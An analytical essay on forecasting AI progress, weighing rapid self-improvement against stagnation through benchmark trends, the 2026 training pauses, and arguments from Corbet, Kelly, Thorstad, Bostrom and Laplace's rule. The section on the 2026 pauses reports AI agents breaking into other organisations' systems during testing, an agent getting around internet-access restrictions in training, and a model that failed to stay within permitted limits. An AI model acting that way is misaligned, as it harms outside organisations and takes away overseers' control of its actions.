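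Others expect much faster progress. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in May 2026 that there was a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. In Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a simple extrapolation of METR's results puts full self-improvement less than a year away. Mowshowitz also lists ways this could be wrong, including undiscovered bottlenecks and the companies deciding to stop.

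Recent forecasts were often too cautious. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. These errors are a good reason to take rapid progress over the next year or two seriously, but they are much weaker evidence about the following decades, when limits on chips, money and experiments would matter more.

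### The pauses of 2026

Developers can also slow AI progress on purpose, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability. OpenAI then paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic paused some higher-risk training for several weeks after its models broke into other organisations' systems.

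In September, OpenAI announced a broader pause on training, testing and using its most capable models with outside tools, after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training. The company also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its permitted limits in tests, Reuters reported.

None of this stopped development for long. GPT-6.1 may never come out, but OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about seven weeks after the news that it had shelved the earlier model. Anthropic finished training runs for three unreleased models between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

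On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei called on the industry to improve AI more slowly so that safety work could catch up. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Donald Trump and Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia disagreed. METR's inspection took place during the same months, so Anthropic was speeding up around the time Amodei called for a slowdown.

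Supporters of a slowdown still have to agree on what to slow and how to check it. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that in November OpenAI published figures on how well its models predict text after the first stage of training and proposed using them to measure the pace of AI development. A shared measure would help companies verify an agreement, but each would still have reason to fear that a rival outside the agreement might take the lead.

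During a pause, people stop working on a technology that they could still improve, whereas on a plateau they keep working without improving it much. Suppose an index rises by 15 points a year and every developer pauses for two months. Growth then resumes at the old rate, but later scores are 2.5 points lower than they would have been. If developers paused for two months every year, average growth would fall by a sixth, to 12.5 points a year.

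The pauses of 2026 lasted weeks and applied to particular companies. They show that developers will accept some delay after a serious incident, so it is reasonable for any forecast to include short interruptions. A permanent worldwide halt, which could cause lasting stagnation, would need much more political support than Amodei's proposal received.

### Misreading the scores

Output can grow less than AI scores do. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. METR researcher Kwa (2026) estimates from this that coding agents had made researchers more than twice but less than eight times as productive, because writing code is only part of their job. Some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

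Workers' own estimates are unreliable too. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said its best internal model made them about twelve times as productive, while METR found that the company's progress had roughly doubled. Technical workers in a wider survey by METR (2026) estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew of earlier studies in which people overestimated how much AI helped them.

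The Decoder argues that tests of what AI can do alone reveal little about how much it speeds up people. A better test would compare the same researchers with and without AI. The gap between what AI can do and how much it raises productivity is even wider for the economy as a whole. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three.

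The opposite error is to conclude that a technology has reached its limit because its test scores are close to the maximum. Suppose a model starts with a 50% chance of solving each problem in a benchmark, so its odds are 1 to 1, and each new version doubles those odds. After five new versions it scores 97%, a gain of 47 points. After five more it scores 99.9%, a gain of only 3 points, although its odds again improved by a factor of 32.

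METR's time horizons could mislead in the same way. If METR's longest tasks take about 16 hours, a model that can handle a week's work and one that can handle a month's will both complete nearly all of them. To detect a plateau, METR would need tasks that the best models still fail, and newer models built with at least as much effort would have to fail them just as often.

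## Weighing the simplicity argument against sudden superhuman intelligence

A few years of rapid progress in AI can't settle what will happen over decades or centuries. Anyone who looks that far ahead also has to decide how plausible each future was before the latest evidence came in. To many people, a sudden jump to superhuman intelligence sounds far-fetched, while stagnation sounds like ordinary history. Put as an argument, their reasoning runs:

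1. Other things being equal, we should prefer the hypothesis that assumes least.
2. Sudden superhuman intelligence requires several steps that nobody has ever taken.
3. Stagnation and decline have happened many times.
4. Stagnation or decline is therefore likelier than sudden superhuman intelligence.

Nobody seems to have published this argument in full, so this version combines claims that different writers defend separately. *A Less Terrifying Universe?* (Corbet, 2025) uses a preference for dull explanations to account for the absence of visible alien civilisations. Kelly (2017) lists five unproven assumptions behind the expectation of superhuman AI. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) argues that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence. The premise about stagnation comes from the historical record of collapses and plateaus. None of the three writers concludes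 that technology is about to stagnate.

The idea of sudden superhuman intelligence dates from 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that surpassed every human at every intellectual activity, including designing machines. It could therefore design a better machine, which could design a better one still, in an "intelligence explosion". Good thought such a machine would probably exist before 2000. In 1993 Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. Both dates have passed without superhuman intelligence. These failed predictions are a reason to distrust confident forecasts of when it will arrive, but they are poor evidence that nobody will ever build such a machine.

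### Corbet's mundane galaxy

Self-copying probes could spread across the galaxy in a short time by astronomical standards, yet nobody has found a trace of any. Astronomers call this the Fermi paradox. Corbet proposes that the most mundane physically feasible explanation is the most likely. In his picture, the galaxy contains a modest number of civilisations, perhaps 100,000, and technology levels off in all of them. They may be far ahead of us, but they have made no further leap as large as the use of electricity. They don't build Dyson spheres, structures around a star that would capture its energy, because these are impossible or pointless.

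His evidence that technology levels off is weak. He cites the disputed finding that papers and patents have become less disruptive, slower growth in the power of the fastest supercomputers, and a fall in American energy use per person since 1979. Energy use is a poor measure of capability, since a modern lamp gives more light for less power. He adds that answers to open questions in physics, such as what dark matter is, may have no practical use. That may be true, but nobody in 1800 could have foreseen what studying electricity would lead to.

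The silence of the galaxy doesn't show that technology has a limit, because a galaxy with no other civilisations would be just as silent. Corbet rejects that explanation because it would make humanity exceptional, but his own account has us living at an exceptional time. Suppose, with invented figures, that a typical civilisation grows rapidly for 500 years and then spends a million years on a plateau. Only about one in 2,000 would still be growing at any moment.

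Corbet's explanation also has to hold for every civilisation. If each of 100,000 civilisations had a 0.01% chance of filling the galaxy with probes, the chance that none did so would be about 0.005%. Corbet admits that this may be the weakest part of his argument. He suggests that explorers lose interest after meeting several civilisations much like their own, and fear that their probes might become dangerous. Finding a single Dyson sphere or powerful beacon would refute his hypothesis, so it is more testable than most forecasts. Even if he is right, the ceiling could be far above today's technology, so his argument gives little reason to expect stagnation this century.

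### Simple laws and simple outcomes

A law that predicts a plateau can be more complicated than one that predicts growth, even though a plateau seems simple because nothing happens on it. For example, the rule "each number is double the last" fits the sequence 2, 4, 8, 16 and predicts 32. The rule "the numbers double until the fourth and then stay at 16" also fits, but it adds a stopping point that nothing in the sequence suggests. Scientists usually look for simplicity in the laws themselves. Newton's law of gravity is short, although the motions it produces can be very intricate.

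By that standard, someone who expects technology to level off in the next decade has to explain why it would happen then. But simplicity isn't an argument for endless exponential growth either. World output grew very slowly before 1800, so any law that covers the whole record must allow for a change of pace. Growth at today's rate also can't continue for ten thousand years, for the physical reasons Karnofsky gives. A preference for simple laws is therefore a reason to doubt an unexplained stop in the near future, but a much weaker guide to the distant future.

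The philosopher David Chalmers argued in 2010 that, unless something prevents it, within centuries machines will surpass the most intelligent human by as much as that person surpasses a mouse. Robin Hanson replied that much the same conclusion follows from extending past trends, without a special theory of self-improving machines. Civilisation as a whole can already perform many mental tasks far better than our ancestors of 100,000 years ago could. If its mental capacity keeps growing, and especially if growth speeds up again as it did with farming and industry, that capacity should be vast within a few centuries.

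Part of Hanson's case is weak. He cites the rise in IQ scores, but not all of that rise reflected greater intelligence. He also counts the combined abilities of people and machines, so a civilisation could meet his standard without any single superhuman system. Still, his reply damages the simplicity argument because he derives an enormous increase in mental capacity from one familiar assumption, though he gives much less reason to expect that increase to be sudden.

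*Moar Trash-talking Singularitarianism* argues that we easily mistake a temporary trend for destiny, because we are adapted to a situation that is brief on a cosmic scale but longer than a lifetime. The warning is fair, but it applies just as well to someone in 1700 who saw four centuries of little change and assumed that things would always stay that way.

### Kelly's five assumptions

Kelly's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published in *Wired* and on The Technium, argues that people who expect AI to take over soon rely on five assumptions that lack evidence. Superhuman intelligence depends on some of them more than others.

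| Assumption | Kelly's objection | Does superhuman intelligence require it? |
|---|---|---|
| AI is already getting smarter exponentially | Only the resources put into AI grow exponentially | No, though a sudden arrival requires rapid improvement |
| AI will have a general-purpose mind like ours | Human minds are specialised, and every design involves trade-offs | In part: it must beat people at most tasks, but need not beat every specialised machine |
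| Human intelligence can run on silicon | Only brain-like tissue could think like a human in real time | No, since a machine could solve the same problems differently |
| Intelligence can grow without limit | No physical quantity is infinite, and the limit may be near us | No, but the limit must be well above human level |
| Superintelligence could solve most problems | Science needs experiments as well as thought | No, but a rapid transformation of the world does |

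Kelly is right that intelligence has many dimensions. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence, and a squirrel remembers where it buried thousands of acorns better than any person could. But a machine could be better than people on each of many dimensions, even if nobody combines them into a single score.

He also points out that after two centuries of industry, machines together outdo people at running, lifting and cutting, yet no single machine outdoes an average person at every physical task. If AI develops in the same way, there may never be a single superhuman mind. This might make little difference to technological progress, since a thousand specialised systems working together could still do research that people can't.

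Kelly asks why human intelligence could not already be the maximum. In chess it isn't, since programs beat the best human players. Transistors switch millions of times faster than neurons fire, and a data centre can be much larger than a brain. These facts don't establish how far human ability in science or politics could be exceeded, but it would be a remarkable coincidence if evolution had stopped at the limit.

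Some of his evidence is out of date. In 2017 he could find no sign that AI's performance was growing exponentially. Since then, the length of the programming tasks that AI can complete has grown roughly exponentially for several years, though task length is not the same as intelligence. His point about experiments has held up better, because AI can't speed up the biological processes in the cells or patients being studied.

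Kelly's essay gives no reason to expect stagnation, even if all of it is right. Kelly predicts many new kinds of mind, some of which will help people solve problems they could not solve alone. He thinks these minds will be "extra-human" rather than superhuman, meaning outside our experience but not necessarily above it.

### Thorstad's doubts about explosive growth

Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, grants for the sake of argument that AI may come close to human intelligence, but he denies that we have good reason to expect self-improving machines to improve at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Intelligence that grew by 2% a year would take almost 350 years to rise a thousandfold, or 20 years if it doubled every two years. In one of Bostrom's models, it doubles in 7.5 months, rises a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes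 infinite at 18 months.

Several of Thorstad's reasons are the familiar ones of bottlenecks, physical limits and ideas getting harder to find. As evidence for the last, he notes that American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s.

He also argues that performance rises much more slowly than computing power. Neil Thompson and colleagues found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding. The number of transistors on the best chips grew by a factor of about 33 million between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times as intelligent.

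But whether a gain looks linear depends on the scale. In chess, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten times as much as the opponent, and a player rated 800 points above should score about a hundred times as much. If a program's rating rises by 400 points every decade, the rating grows linearly while the ratio of the program's expected score to a fixed opponent's grows exponentially. Thorstad's figures therefore don't show that ability grows slowly, but they do support his complaint that people who predict a thousandfold rise in intelligence should say what they are measuring.

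Chalmers claimed that any rise in intelligence brings at least a proportionate rise in the ability to design intelligent systems. As evidence, he argued that a fairly small difference in ability separated Alan Turing, who designed a computer, from an average person, who designs nothing important. Thorstad answers that one case from the start of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available, can't show that the pattern would last through many rounds of self-improvement. Many people as intelligent as Turing also designed no computers. This reply is convincing, and Chalmers would need much more evidence to establish a general rule.

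Rising difficulty could stop an intelligence explosion. The writer Ramez Naam concluded that if designing a mind N times as intelligent were N² times as hard, an AI twice as intelligent as its makers could design only a mind 70% as intelligent as itself. But this contradicts the starting point, in which makers with an ability of 1 built an AI with an ability of 2. Given that start, the same rule lets the AI build one with an ability of 2.8. The next would reach 3.4, and later ones would approach a limit of 4. Self-improvement would fade out, but only after machines had become much more able than the people who began it.

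Thorstad defines an extraordinary claim as one with a low probability before we consider the evidence. Calling sudden superhuman intelligence extraordinary therefore doesn't show that its probability is low. That probability depends partly on which past cases we count. He gives good reasons to doubt an intelligence explosion within months, but they don't rule out machines surpassing human ability over several decades.

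### Stagnation that ends and stagnation that doesn't

The premise that stagnation has happened many times is true of individual regions, and of the whole world if the slow progress of most past centuries counts as stagnation. But worldwide stagnation that never ends has no precedent.

| Claim | Past cases | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| A region stagnates or declines | Many | Regional causes |
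| World technology advances very slowly for centuries | Most of history before 1800 | Few researchers, or inventions that seldom lead to others |
| World technology stops advancing for good | None | Research ends everywhere, or every route fails, permanently |
| Machines eventually surpass people at almost everything | None | Research continues and at least one route works |
| Machines do so within months or a few years of matching people | None | A route works, and ability grows faster than the next step gets harder |

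The simplicity argument is much weaker as a case for permanent stagnation than for temporary stagnation, because permanent stagnation and sudden superhuman intelligence are both unprecedented. Temporary stagnation is more plausible, but it doesn't settle what happens in the long run. Suppose, to take invented figures, that capability repeatedly grows by 1% a year for 200 years and then stalls for 600. It would be stagnant three quarters of the time, yet after three cycles it would be about 390 times its starting level.

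The timescale makes a similar difference to the likelihood of superhuman intelligence. If the chance of reaching it were 0.5% each year (again an invented figure), it would be 14% within 30 years, 63% within 200 and over 99% within a thousand. Someone could therefore reasonably doubt that it will come soon but expect it eventually. Bostrom notes that "sudden" and "soon" are separate claims, although people who believe one usually believe the other. Superhuman intelligence could arrive abruptly in 2400, or gradually within the next thirty years.

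### What could hold technology near today's level

Bostrom finds it implausible that technology has just reached its final level. The historian of technology Vaclav Smil describes the past six generations as the time of the fastest and deepest change in 5,000 years of recorded history. A halt now would end several long trends at once. In 2007, Bostrom calculated that the world would be seven times richer by 2050 if its economy kept growing at the pace of the previous half century. Growth has since been slower, but even at 3.7% a year, the pace of 2000 to 2019, the world would be nearly five times richer by then.

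Bostrom also names technologies that are already foreseeable, such as treatments that slow ageing. People who kept the death rate of a 20-year-old would live about a thousand years on average. He asks anyone who doubts such advances whether they think they will never happen or just won't happen soon, and whether they would still doubt them over a period of 10,000 years.

Technology might instead advance for a while and then level off before fundamentally changing the human condition. Bostrom considers three possible causes. The laws of nature might rule out further progress, but he sees no law that does. People might decide to stop, but he doubts that such a decision could hold everywhere and forever. Or the remaining steps might be too difficult.

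If engineers could divide the work into steps that each worked, difficulty would only delay progress. For difficulty to stop progress, the next technologies would have to be huge systems that fail if anything is wrong and nobody could build by trial and error or from separately tested parts.

Take a system of 10,000 parts, each with a 99.9% chance of being right. If engineers can test the parts separately, they will find about ten faulty ones and replace them. If they can test only the finished system and have to rebuild everything after each failure, they will need about 22,000 attempts on average. With 100,000 parts they would effectively never succeed.

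Some real systems have this kind of problem. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that safety devices can make complex systems less safe, because they add parts that can interact in unexpected ways. Extra guards at a site, for example, also mean more people a thief could recruit.

Present-day AI doesn't fit the description well. Developers train a model by making many small adjustments that reduce its errors, which is an automated form of trial and error. Evolution also produced human brains through a long series of changes, and each intermediate animal had to survive. Larger AI systems could still become too complicated to control or repair, so complexity may limit how far people can safely rely on them before it limits their capabilities.

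Bostrom's main objection is that a plateau would require barriers to AI, biotechnology, nanotechnology and every other route to a fundamentally different human condition. A limit on how complex societies can become, like the one Tainter describes, might affect all of these routes together. But Bostrom doubts that these technologies need a society much more complex than today's.

### Multiplying the steps on both sides

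The best mathematical support for the simplicity argument is that a series of likely steps can be unlikely as a whole. If sudden superhuman intelligence requires five steps, and each has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all five is 0.8⁵, or 33%.

Permanent stagnation also depends on several conditions. If there are three independent routes to much greater capability, and each has a 60% chance of failing, the chance that all three fail is 0.6³, or about 22%. All these probabilities are invented, and the two results need not add up to 100%, because technology could also keep advancing without a sudden jump.

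The routes may not be independent, because they could all fail for the same reason, such as a lasting shortage of researchers. If there is a 30% chance of an obstacle that stops all three, and each route still has a 60% chance of failing overall, the chance that they all fail rises from 22% to about 36%. Success at one step can also make later steps more likely to succeed. If the first step in the other example has an 80% chance, but completing it raises the chance of each later step to 95%, the chance of all five is 65%.

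A forecaster can also make any future look unlikely by dividing it into more steps. If someone split each of the five steps in two and gave every half an 80% chance, the total would drop from 33% to 11%. To keep the total at 33%, each half would need about an 89% chance. Dividing a permanent decision to halt technology into steps can make it look unlikely too. Enough people would have to want the ban, every country would have to comply, the ban would have to last, and it would have to work without tools, such as mind control, that would transform human life. If each of these four conditions had an 80% chance, the chance of meeting them all would be 41%.

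### Laplace's rule and the choice of past cases

Another way to set a starting probability is to count past attempts. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for events whose underlying chance is unknown. If every possible yearly chance from 0 to 1 seems equally likely at first, then the probability of n years in a row without the event is 1/(n + 1). After n such years:

chance that it happens in the next m years = m / (n + m + 1)

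AI research is usually dated from a 1956 workshop. That makes 70 years without superhuman intelligence, so the rule gives a 30/101, or about 30%, chance of it in the next 30 years. But our species is about 300,000 years old. If all those years count as failures, the chance is 30/300,031, or 0.01%.

The two answers differ by a factor of about 3,000, and mathematics alone can't settle which is better. The longer period is a poor guide because it is mostly years when nobody had a computer or was trying to build an intelligent machine. The shorter period is also flawed because researchers put far more effort into AI in 2026 than in 1956. If effort doubled every ten years, the next 30 years would contain seven times as much effort as all the years before. Counting effort instead of years, with the past as 70 units and the future as 490, raises the chance to 87%.

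Laplace's starting assumption also strongly favours early success. In 1956 it would have given a 50% chance of superhuman intelligence within a year. If we start from a 1% chance in that first year, as though 98 years of failure had come before it, the chance for the next 30 years from now falls from 30% to 15%.

The rule also applies to growth. World technology has advanced quickly for about 200 years without stopping, so the rule gives a 30/231, or 13%, chance that rapid growth stops in the next 30 years, and an 83% chance that it stops at some time in the next thousand. Someone who uses the rule to dismiss superhuman intelligence should accept that it also makes an early end to growth fairly unlikely.

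These figures show that "it has never happened" is weak evidence unless people could have made it happen and were trying to. None of them is a good forecast, but the 70-year count is more reasonable than the 300,000-year one, so the starting probability should be well above 0.01%. How much higher it should be depends on how much weight we give to recent effort.

### How evidence changes the odds

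A starting preference for stagnation should matter less as evidence comes in. Bayes' rule states by how much:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if stagnation is coming / its probability if advance will continue)

Suppose someone starts with odds of 4 to 1 for stagnation over continued advance, an 80% chance of stagnation. They then see evidence that is ten times as likely under continued advance as under stagnation. The odds become 4 to 10, and the chance of stagnation falls to 29%.

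How strongly the rapid improvement of AI counts against stagnation depends on when the stagnation is supposed to begin. A person who said in 2020 that AI had reached its limit should have changed their mind by now. Someone who expects a plateau in 2060 could have predicted the same improvement, so it hardly affects their view. If the evidence is only twice as likely under continued advance as under stagnation, a person who gave stagnation an 80% chance should lower that to 67%.

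People can also easily count the same evidence several times. Benchmark scores, task lengths and company revenue have all risen, partly because the same models got better. If each rise were ten times more likely under continued advance than under stagnation, someone who treated the three as independent would put the odds of stagnation against advance at 4 to 1,000 and think stagnation almost impossible. If the three measures are really one piece of evidence, the probability of stagnation is still 29%.

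### Who has to prove what

Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that people disagree about the future of AI mainly because they have different beliefs about how technology changes over long periods. They describe three possible worlds, which differ in how fast innovations and bottlenecks grow. In a stagnation world, bottlenecks grow faster. In a steady-state world, both grow at the same rate. In a singularity world, innovations grow faster and make further innovations easier.

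Each world in the table has an invented growth path. Capability starts at 1 and grows by 1% a year at first. The growth rate then shrinks by 1% a year, stays the same or rises by 1% a year.

| World | After 20 years | After 100 years | After 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stagnation | 1.20 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| Steady state | 1.22 | 2.7 | 148 |
| Singularity | 1.25 | 5.6 | More than 10⁶⁰ |

Twenty years of data would barely distinguish between these worlds, as with the curves fitted to world output, so people can agree about the present and still disagree about the future. The last figure is physically impossible. Even the singularity path is gradual here, and a sudden jump would require innovations to outpace bottlenecks by much more.

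Fisher and Severini argue that anyone who believes human-level AI is coming and will transform society must show that intelligence need not be biological, that long-run historical patterns will persist, and that technology will keep growing exponentially. They think being certain of all this takes something closer to faith than science. They are right about certainty, but they ask too much in requiring technology as a whole to grow exponentially. AI could surpass people after another decade or two of progress in computing, even if transport and medicine hardly changed.

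People who predict a levelling off also need evidence. Fisher and Severini recall that in 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to settle at about 72%, whereas about 92% of Americans now use it. On the other side, the American historian Henry Adams extended the growth of coal mining to technology in general. Like Modis, he chose a curve first and based his forecast on it, predicting in 1909 that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

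The more definite a claim is, the more evidence it should require. Someone who names the decade in which machines will suddenly surpass people has to explain how each bottleneck will be overcome by then. Someone who says that progress will end for good has to name a cause that works everywhere and explain why nobody will ever remove it. The view that progress will continue for some time at an uncertain pace needs much less evidence.

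Beliefs about future progress can also affect it. Fisher and Severini warn that companies and governments that think superhuman AI is inevitable will race to build it first, which makes it more likely. Belief in stagnation could make it less likely by cutting off investment, as in Vinge's Age of Failed Dreams.
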